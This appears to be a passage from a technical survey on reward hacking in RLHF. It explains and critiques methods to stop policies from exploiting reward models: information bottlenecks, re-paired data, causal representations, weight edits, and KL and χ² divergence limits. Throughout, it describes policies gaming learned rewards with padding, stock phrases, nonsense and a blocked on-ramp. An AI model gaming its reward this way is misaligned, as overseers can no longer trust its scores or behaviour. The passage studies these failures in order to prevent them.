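Developers train a policy to write answers that the reference policy rarely or never wrote, and some of these should be unusually good. Mahalanobis distance has no sign, so it can't distinguish them from unusually bad ones. If one direction in the latent code represents quality, an answer four standard deviations better than average is as far out as one four standard deviations worse. MOP therefore has the same weakness as KL divergence, since it measures how large a change is but not whether the change is good.

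This seems to have caused little trouble in the experiments by Miao and colleagues, since most normal answers stayed near the reference policy's. But these were mostly chat tasks, where the trained policy's good answers probably resemble the reference policy's better ones. A policy that learns to solve problems its reference policy never solved would be a harder test.

Answers can also get worse without any of them being unusual. In the earlier example, a length bonus raised the share of long answers from 50% to 79%. Suppose a latent code gives long answers +1 and short answers −1. Every answer is then exactly one standard deviation from the reference average, both before and after training, so the MOP stays at zero. But the average code moves from 0 to 0.58. With 200 answers, that is about eight standard errors, so a test on the average would easily detect the shift. The test would also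 respond, though less strongly, to the harmless rise to 58% that comes from optimising for accuracy alone.

InfoRM might not detect the padding at all. Its training is supposed to remove irrelevant information from the code, and if that includes length, a change in length cannot show up there. The better the training removes such information, the more the test depends on hacked answers also being bad in ways that raters care about.

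Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers before stopping a training run. A MOP of 5% on 1,000 test prompts leaves 50 answers to read per checkpoint, which is manageable. Readers would quickly recognise endless good wishes or a needless refusal, but would have more trouble spotting an incorrect program that passes every test they think of.

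## Can a reward model be trained to ignore what does not matter?

Developers can try to stop a reward model from scoring answers on irrelevant features by limiting how much information it keeps about each answer, changing its training data, or splitting its internal representation or its score into parts. They can also edit the model after training. All these methods need some way to tell which features are irrelevant, and ordinary preference comparisons often don't provide enough information to determine this.

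### Compressing each answer

InfoRM, whose latent code served as a detector in the previous section, uses an information bottleneck. Let T be a prompt together with an answer, S the short code that the network computes from it, and Y the raters' choice. Miao and colleagues want to maximise

I(S; Y) − λ · I(T; S | Y)

The first term is the information that the code carries about the raters' choice. The second is any other information the code carries about the text, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. Nobody can compute either term exactly for a large network, so training uses bounds on them.

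The first term equals H(Y) − H(Y | S), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) depends only on the data. For any predicted probability q,

−H(Y | S) ≥ E[ log q(Y | S) ]

because the gap between the two sides is a KL divergence, which is never negative. InfoRM takes q from the Bradley–Terry model, with a small network g that turns each code into a score. Raising the right-hand side then means lowering the usual comparison loss.

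For the second term, the network computes S from T alone, which gives

I(T; S | Y) = I(T; S) − I(S; Y)

InfoRM instead penalises I(T; S), which is at least as large as the original term. This also penalises useful information, but by the same identity it only changes the effective λ slightly. A weight of 0.1 on I(T; S) is equivalent to a weight of 0.11 on the original term.

I(T; S) is the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for one text and its distribution over all texts. The second distribution is unknown, so InfoRM substitutes a standard normal distribution, which can only make the figure larger. If a code dimension has mean m and standard deviation v for a given text, its charge is

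½ ( m² + v² − 1 − log v² )

The charge is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, which makes that dimension pure noise whatever the text. Adding the charges over all dimensions gives K(t), and the complete loss is

loss = −log σ( g(s_w) − g(s_l) ) + λ · ( K(t_w) + K(t_l) )

where w marks the winner and l the loser. Training adds random noise to each code, so the network has to pay to make a feature stand out.

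A simple case shows which features are worth paying for. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair has a certain feature, and that answer wins with probability q. Suppose also that the feature is unrelated to everything else in the answers. A code that carries *i* nats about which answer has the feature can carry at most (2q − 1)² · *i* nats about which answer wins. Keeping the feature therefore pays only if

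(2q − 1)² > λ

With λ = 0.1, the bottleneck keeps a feature only if it predicts the winner in more than about 66% of pairs. It would discard length if the longer answer won 60% of the time and keep it if the longer answer won 80% of the time. It would treat a relevant feature with the same q identically, because the calculation does not depend on why the feature predicts the label.

The method nevertheless worked well in Miao and colleagues' chat and summarisation experiments. They trained policies with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their answers. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

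| Other policy's reward model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with a KL penalty in policy training | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble of several reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

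InfoRM also led to much shorter answers than the ordinary reward model on a dozen sets of prompts. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so its length bias probably doesn't explain these wins. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed (73.7% against 73.6% for helpfulness), which is another case where accuracy is a poor guide to the resulting policy.

The result depends heavily on the penalty weight λ. On the harmlessness prompts, the trained policy beat its starting point in 75.8% of decided comparisons with λ = 0.1, but in only 54.6% with λ = 2. This fits the theory. A code cannot carry more information about the raters' choice than about the text, so when λ exceeds 1, the penalty outweighs any benefit and the best code is empty.

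*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that InfoRM did badly on mathematics. On problems like those in training, reinforcement learning with InfoRM lowered the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%, while an ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8%. Many solutions from the policy trained with InfoRM stopped early or left out the marked final answer that the grading program checked.

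Yang and colleagues also replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one. This lowered the ordinary reward model's score in 65.0% of cases and InfoRM's in only 29.1%. The bottleneck had apparently discarded much of the information that mattered most. Yang and colleagues used the settings that Miao and colleagues recommend for dialogue, so InfoRM might have done better with a smaller λ.

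### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, change the training comparisons instead of the network. They assume that a label depends on how well each answer meets the prompt and on "artefacts", features of the answers unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold text and stock phrases. Under this assumption, an artefact would help an answer just as much with a different prompt, so nobody has to list the artefacts.

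Each training example consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser. Liu and colleagues combine it with two other examples chosen at random, which gives six answers. Keeping the first example's prompt, they can form 15 pairs, of which 14 are new:

- In eight of the new pairs, one answer was written for the prompt and the other was not. The answer written for the prompt wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
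- In the other six, neither answer was written for the prompt. These pairs count as ties, so the reward model should predict a 50% chance for each answer.

Suppose 60% of winners and 40% of losers contain bold text, independently of each other. In the original pairs where only one answer has bold text, that answer wins 69% of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the winner and loser are equally likely to have bold text, so bold text doesn't predict which answer wins. Over all nine pairs with a winner, the 69% falls to 52%. The ties also penalize a bonus for bold text.

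Most of the new pairs are too easy for the model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 20 percentage points. Adding these pairs increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

They tested the result with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The length-controlled win rate in the table estimates how often a policy's answers would beat GPT-4's if both were the same length.

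| | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on RewardBench | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy on hard chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Length-controlled win rate after DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Answer length after DPO (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 |
| Length-controlled win rate, best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from length. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with ODIN, an older method that splits the reward into one score that follows length and another that doesn't, and uses only the second. That policy's length-controlled win rate was 48.3%, so a method aimed only at length achieved nearly four fifths of RRM's gain. The tied pairs contributed little, since leaving them out lowered RRM's win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%.

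In another test, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to a random share of new answers and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which adds a different kind of training example, also reports that re-pairing was effective.

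Liu and colleagues present a proof that artefacts no longer influence the label once the new pairs are in the training data, but the argument covers only the new pairs. The original pairs are still there, and in the example the answer with bold text still wins 69% of them. A network could fit both sets of pairs by giving a bonus for bold text only to answers that suit the prompt. It would then favour suitable answers over unsuitable ones, treat two unsuitable answers as tied, and still use bold text to choose between two suitable ones. The data allow this solution, although the experiments suggest that the actual network mostly didn't learn it.

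### Rewriting answers to a different length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, name length as the irrelevant feature from the start. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write variants that changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, and others that kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong ones. A separate classifier checked whether the meaning had changed as intended.

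They then scored the original pairs with a reward model and repeated the comparison using the variants that kept the meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these variants reversed the model's preference. By this measure, 47% of pairs were length-biased, although the rate would probably be lower in data not selected for long winning responses.

For a biased pair in which the model favours the longer answer A over B, the new training data contain two kinds of comparison:

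- B beats A′, a version of A with the same meaning and B's length.
- A beats A″, a version of A with the same length and worse content.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A 1 point for content and answer B 1.5, and adds a point per 100 words. If A has 200 words and B has 100, A wins by 3 to 2.5. Cutting A to 100 words lowers its score to 2, so the new label marks B as the better answer. But the reward model produced this label, and raters have not confirmed it. If A's content deserved 2 points, the new label is wrong and training on it reinforces the mistake. Kim and colleagues assume that a preference between answers of equal length reflects their content.

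Retraining reduced the reward model's preference for length. On pairs from a public chatbot website where people had chosen a much shorter answer, the model agreed with them 24.9% of the time before retraining and 49.3% after. But guessing would give 50%, and the retrained model's average accuracy on RewardBench was only 50.6%. The model stopped favouring long answers, but there is little reason to think that it learned to judge content. The website test would also miss overcorrection, since a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

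The policies improved more than you would expect from these figures. Against answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, the policy trained with the retrained reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained with the original, and its answers were about half as long on average. It isn't clear how such an inaccurate reward model led to a better policy, though a fixed benchmark can miss differences between reward models that matter when they score the policy's own answers.

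### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives irrelevant information a place of its own. The language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer, h, feeds two codes: z_c, with 128 numbers, for what should determine the reward, and z_n, with 512, for everything else. Only z_c feeds the reward. The training loss is

loss = L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃K_n − λ₄L_adv

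- L_pref is the usual comparison loss, with scores computed from z_c.
- K_c and K_n are compression charges on the two codes, like those in InfoRM.
- L_rec is the error when another network reconstructs h from both codes, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.
- L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a small network that tries to predict the winner from z_n. The adversary learns to lower this loss, while the encoder learns to raise it.

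The design resembles the one Fu and colleagues used for camera images and has a similar limitation. If longer answers usually win, information about length in z_n helps the adversary, so training pushes it out of z_n. The reconstruction term then favours storing length in z_c, where it can affect the reward.

Yang and colleagues prove that a learned code can recover the relevant information up to a one-to-one transformation. The proof assumes data from several environments in which the irrelevant features vary enough while the link between relevant features and reward stays the same. It also assumes that the learned code has the same distribution in every environment, but the training loss does not enforce this because it makes no reference to environments.

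The experimental results are better than this criticism suggests. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and compared the groups' average normalised rewards. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for a version with a single compressed code. The baseline models tended to penalise long solutions. However, harder problems often need longer solutions, and scores for different problems aren't strictly comparable, so lengthening the same solution would be a more direct test.

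Their sycophancy test used a stock phrase instead of actual flattery. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing answers in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer won 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of answers at random, so it no longer predicted which answer would win.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the altered test | Change from training and testing on unaltered data (points) |
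|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 |

In 42% of the test pairs, only one answer has the phrase. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone, and kept its accuracy of about 70% on the rest, would lose around 8 points overall. The ordinary model lost more than that, so training with the phrase had probably also made it learn less about content.

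Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy on this test from 70.6% to 67.3%. Yang and colleagues say the adversary keeps reward information out of z_n, but that doesn't explain why the phrase had so little influence through z_c. Accuracy fell to 46.0% without the compression penalties, so they evidently matter too.

CausalRM also responded more strongly to whether the final answer was correct. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one lowered its score 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the familiar kinds of mathematics problem, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary model. These results complement the other two tests, because a reward model that ignored everything would pass any test of insensitivity to length.

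### Splitting the score

Another approach divides the reward into a part that ignores the prompt and a part that depends on it, as Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025:

r(x, y) = r_free(y) + r_related(x, y)

One simple definition of the prompt-free part is the average score an answer gets when paired with other prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for accuracy and 0.5 for length. The answer "George Eliot", with a note on her real name, scores 1.5 when the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. Paired with questions about boiling water or the capital of Australia, the same answer is wrong but still long, so it scores 0.5. Subtracting this prompt-free part from 1.5 leaves the 1 point for accuracy.

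The calculation does not require anyone to identify length as irrelevant, but it assumes, as RRM does, that any feature of an answer that is independent of the prompt is irrelevant. This is wrong for clear writing, which is valuable in almost any answer. The assumption also does not rule out flattery that repeats the user's opinion, because such flattery depends on the prompt. The average can also be unreliable, because ordinary training data contain no mismatched prompts and answers from which the model could learn how to score them.

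### Editing a finished reward model

A developer can also change a reward model without retraining it. The final layer usually multiplies the network's activations h by a list of weights w, so the score is w · h plus a constant. Let u be a direction of length 1 in which the activations move when a spurious feature becomes stronger. The edit is

w_new = w − (w · u) u

After this, moving the activations along u no longer changes the score. Removing u from the last layer's activations has the same effect. Mechanistic reward shaping, which Fein and colleagues used to reduce several biases in the audits described earlier, also removes directions from activations.

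*HARVE* (2026) edits the weights to remove several directions at once. It finds these directions using a small number of pairs, each with a good answer and a matching one that exploits the reward model. Its benchmark has 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, and eight reward models failed severely on some of them. *HARVE* reports that the edit made these models more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved their general ability.

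Such edits take little compute, but they can remove useful information that shares a direction with the spurious feature. Suppose w is a unit vector pointing in the direction for how fully an answer covers the question, and this direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for answer length. Removing the length direction then reduces the reward for coverage by 36%. Fein and colleagues encountered this kind of problem with sycophancy. Someone also has to choose the exploits and supply examples, so the edit does not directly protect against an exploit that nobody has noticed.

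### Where could the missing information come from?

In a comparison from May 2026, reward models trained with InfoRM, WARM and RRM all still favoured biased answers. This would be expected if the training labels also favour them, because none of these methods involves asking raters anything new.

New human judgements on pairs that separate the features would address this. With 100 judgements between short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones, the proportion favouring the short answers would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That is easily small enough to distinguish the three rewards that fitted the earlier comparisons equally well.

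Bharadwaj and colleagues' mixed retraining results suggest that reusing old labels is less reliable. Raters would also need to notice the relevant difference, which may take an expert when the long answer is subtly wrong. And each new set of pairs covers only the features someone thought to separate, so a policy may still learn to exploit another.

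## How much protection does staying close to the reference policy give?

Developers can also leave the reward model's errors in place and limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy to exploit them. If the learned reward is fairly accurate on the reference policy's behaviour, its large errors must be rare there, so a policy can exploit them only by making rare behaviour common. The limit works the same way whether the error concerns length, flattery or something nobody has noticed, so developers don't need a list of irrelevant features.

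### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this argument into a guarantee. Suppose the learned reward r and the true reward R have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, as in their definition of a correlated proxy. Then every policy π that does only things the reference policy sometimes does satisfies

(J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R))/σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r))/σ_r − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

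The left side is the improvement in average true reward, measured in standard deviations of R under the reference policy. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in learned reward, measured the same way, which a developer can observe. The second term is a penalty. It contains 1 − ρ², the share of the learned reward's variance that a straight-line fit to the true reward leaves unexplained, and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which measures how much the behaviour has changed:

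χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

Here μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of the two policies, and the sum runs over all states and actions.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them r\* and R\*. The error e = r\* − ρR\* then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under that policy. Because its mean there is 0, its average under π equals the sum of (μ − μ_ref) · e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². The average of r\* under π can therefore exceed ρ times the average of R\* by no more than that amount, and rearranging gives the bound.

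In the earlier example of 100 reference answers, the learned reward gave 1 point for accuracy and 0.5 for length, and ρ was 0.91. Optimising it with β = 0.5 raised the learned reward by 0.54 points, or 0.90 standard deviations, with a χ² divergence of 0.92. The penalty is 0.39, so the lower bound on the gain in true reward is (0.90 − 0.39)/0.91 = 0.56 standard deviations. One standard deviation of true reward is 0.5, so accuracy must have risen from 50% to at least 78%. It rose to 90%.

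The best possible guarantee is weaker for a worse proxy, despite the factor 1/ρ, because the learned reward can't rise enough to make it stronger. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². When √χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.63 standard deviations for ρ = 0.9 and 0.10 for ρ = 0.2.

To make the bound as high as possible, a developer would maximise

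J(π, r) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_r √(1 − ρ²)

The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so the policy that maximizes the bound scores at least zero and can't be worse than the reference policy on average. It may not be any better, though. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero.

### Why χ² is stricter than KL about rare behaviour

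Both divergences depend on μ/μ_ref, the new policy's frequency of a behaviour divided by the reference policy's. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Suppose a policy raises the frequency of one behaviour to 10% and keeps the relative frequencies of all the others the same.

| Frequency under the reference policy | KL divergence (nats) | √χ² |
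|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.75 | 3,162 |

Each time the behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer, KL adds about 0.7 nats, while √χ² grows about 32-fold.

In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly gave 3 points to a rare kind of nonsense. With a KL penalty, at most 81% of answers are accurate, which happens when β is 0.54. Maximising the χ² objective with λ from the formula makes 97% of answers accurate and 3% nonsense.

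### Limiting actions or limiting where they lead

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. For a chatbot that answers once, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. In tasks with many steps, small changes to the actions can add up to a large change in the outcome.

Suppose a reference policy for giving insulin has a 1% chance at each step of a mistake that permanently takes the patient out of the safe range. Over 100 steps, the patient spends an average of about 37 outside it. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, the average rises to 57 steps, although the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.004 nats per step while the patient is still in the safe range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities, including KL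 and χ², can guarantee an improvement in true reward for every correlated proxy. Their counterexample also uses a policy that slightly raises its chance of moving to a worse state from which it can't return.

Differences in occupancy measures are harder to penalise because nobody can calculate them directly in a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs log(μ/μ_ref). The training program subtracts a penalty based on this output from the learned reward, updates the policy, and then updates the discriminator on the policy's new behaviour.

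These penalties were tested in the five settings described earlier. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. "Visits" means the states and actions a policy reaches.

| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Visits, KL | Visits, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
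| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, limiting how far action probabilities moved from the reference policy's prevented the collapse but gave no improvement over that policy. Limiting how far visits moved from the reference policy's brought the true reward most of the way to the −43.4 that a policy trained on the true reward achieved. KL and χ² divergence did about equally well there, so the gain came from limiting visits. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato task.

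The pandemic results show that avoiding harm can be much easier than doing well. The best result with any penalty was −10.24, from a KL penalty on visited states alone, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

The chatbot test used a reward model with 70 million parameters and an 8-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the true reward. The median gain from replacing KL with χ² was only 0.13, but χ² gave more consistent results. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's, the five policies trained with χ² won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. The win rates of the five trained with KL ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of them hacked the reward.

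The strength of the χ² penalty was also easier to choose. Of the nine strengths tested for each divergence, five with χ² gave a median true reward above the reference policy's, compared with two with KL. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a real developer can't do, and a poor choice can be harmful even with χ². In the traffic task, halving the best strength for visits hardly changed the median, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.06 to 30, so at least one run must have collapsed.

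### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how badly a KL penalty can fail in principle. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

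If the reference policy's learned reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite average, then provably some policy has an average learned reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. One such policy raises the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, where c is a constant. These answers add at least about c points to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of their original probability, and with a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows.

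Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and set c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

The last policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so if the high scores are errors, its true reward barely changes despite the 15-point gain. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also fails here, because its normalising sum Z(x) averages exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, and with a heavy tail this average is infinite for every β.

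The χ² bound avoids this problem. By the same inequality as before, a policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². The scores in the table have a standard deviation of 0.87, so a rise of 15 points requires a √χ² of at least 17, however extreme the individual scores are. The bound applies only if the standard deviation is finite. If the chance of exceeding t shrank only as fast as 1/t², the standard deviation would be infinite and the correlation ρ would be undefined.

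Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it and neither has a heavy tail, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. The contrast between light and heavy tails is similar when we select only answers that score above a very high threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the reference policy's level, because nearly all of them scored that high because of their errors.

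Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chatbot looked roughly normal, which means a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot's answers, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot and an average score only about 0.02 higher. This is fairly good evidence that these models' errors don't have heavy tails, but a stronger search might have found worse strings.

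Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error in those experiments depends on the true reward. For example, a reward model might score excellent answers correctly but make large errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores would then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors, even if the errors had a light tail and averaged zero at every level of quality. The χ² bound also covers this case, because its proof doesn't assume independence.

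A simpler remedy for heavy tails is to cap the learned reward. This is usually harmless for a chatbot, but it can remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks, where huge gains and losses do occasionally happen and a capped reward would give the system no reason to account for their full size.

### Preparing for the worst reward with the same correlation

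Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with the learned one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Let G be the improvement in learned reward in standard deviations. They show that the smallest possible improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

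ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

The important change is the subtraction of G². A policy has to change its behaviour to raise the learned reward, and that part of the change can't also contribute to an unrelated error. In the example with accuracy and length, this formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 84%, while the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees 78%.

In experiments on the same five settings, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the original one and remained competitive on the true reward. The first result is partly to be expected, since the method optimises the worst case that the test measures. A more practical finding was that the original method had trained its discriminator too little, so its policies still reached some states that the reference policy never visits, where the bound gives no protection. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this considerably.

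Liu and colleagues also developed a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A developer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This version again requires a list of features, and its advantage shrank when the true reward used features missing from the list.

### Using the reference policy to correct the reward

A policy that stays close to a poor reference policy may remain poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the reference policy for comparison instead. They start from a reward that a person has written and learn a correction g to add to it:

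1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask which is better, a run of this policy or a run of the reference policy.
3. Update g to fit all the answers so far, and repeat.

In the traffic task, the first policy blocks the on-ramp and the reference policy doesn't, so comparing them directly exposes the error. Training discourages any correction when the written reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly. If the ranking is wrong, a correction could match the preferences by either raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's. Training favours lowering the worse run's reward, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that scores too high.

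Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on versions of the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. Their method outperformed training on the original reward with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and its policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks. It still matched or outperformed the other methods when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the comparisons can help even if the reference policy is bad, which is a clear advantage over limiting how far the new policy can move from the reference.

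However, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, and it judged whole runs, which last 5,760 steps in the glucose task. A person would find whole runs much harder to judge. The results also average only three runs per task. In glucose control, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the policy worse again, so the correction had not removed every exploitable error.

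Off-policy corrected reward modelling, a method from 2025, refits the reward model to the policy's own distribution as training proceeds. It reuses the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy writes more often than the reference policy did. If the current policy writes one answer twice as often as the reference policy and another three times as often, a comparison between them gets six times the weight.

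The χ² divergence also limits how much refitting on reweighted comparisons can help. When both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy, reweighting makes N comparisons about as informative as N/(1 + χ²)² ordinary ones. For the policy in the accuracy and length example, 10,000 comparisons are about as informative as 2,700 ordinary ones. For a policy that writes the nonsense from the other example 85% of the time, χ² is 729, and even 100,000 comparisons provide less information than one ordinary comparison. Refitting therefore works best before the policy has moved far from the reference policy. After that, new comparisons are needed.

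### Common padding and rare good answers

Staying close to the reference policy protects the true reward but doesn't remove irrelevant features. If the reference policy already pads many of its answers, a policy can pad more without moving far from it. In the accuracy and length example, the policy that maximises the χ² objective writes only accurate answers, but 95% of them are long, compared with 60% of the reference policy's accurate answers. A developer who cares about padding itself still has to find it and correct the reward.

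The limit also restricts good rare behaviour as much as bad. If a policy makes one rare behaviour more common and changes nothing else, the guarantee becomes positive only when that behaviour scores more than about √((1 − ρ²)/q) standard deviations above average, where q is its frequency under the reference policy. With ρ = 0.91, the threshold is 13 standard deviations for a behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand answers and about 400 for one in a million. A brilliant solution to a problem that the reference policy almost never solves would be very unlikely to score that high. The χ² limit is therefore most suitable when the reference policy is already fairly good and the developer wants to improve it safely.

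The guarantee also depends on ρ, and estimating ρ requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Rare errors are easy to miss in such a sample. If the sample in the nonsense example contained no nonsense, the estimated correlation would be 1. The formula would then set λ to zero, and the optimal policy would write only nonsense.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward, but each worst case assumes that the chosen ρ is right. It is safer to assume a lower correlation than the data suggest. In the nonsense example, a developer who assumed 0.9 instead of the actual 0.98 would get a policy with 99% accurate answers. But a rare good answer would then have to score more than twice as far above average before the policy could learn to give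 it.
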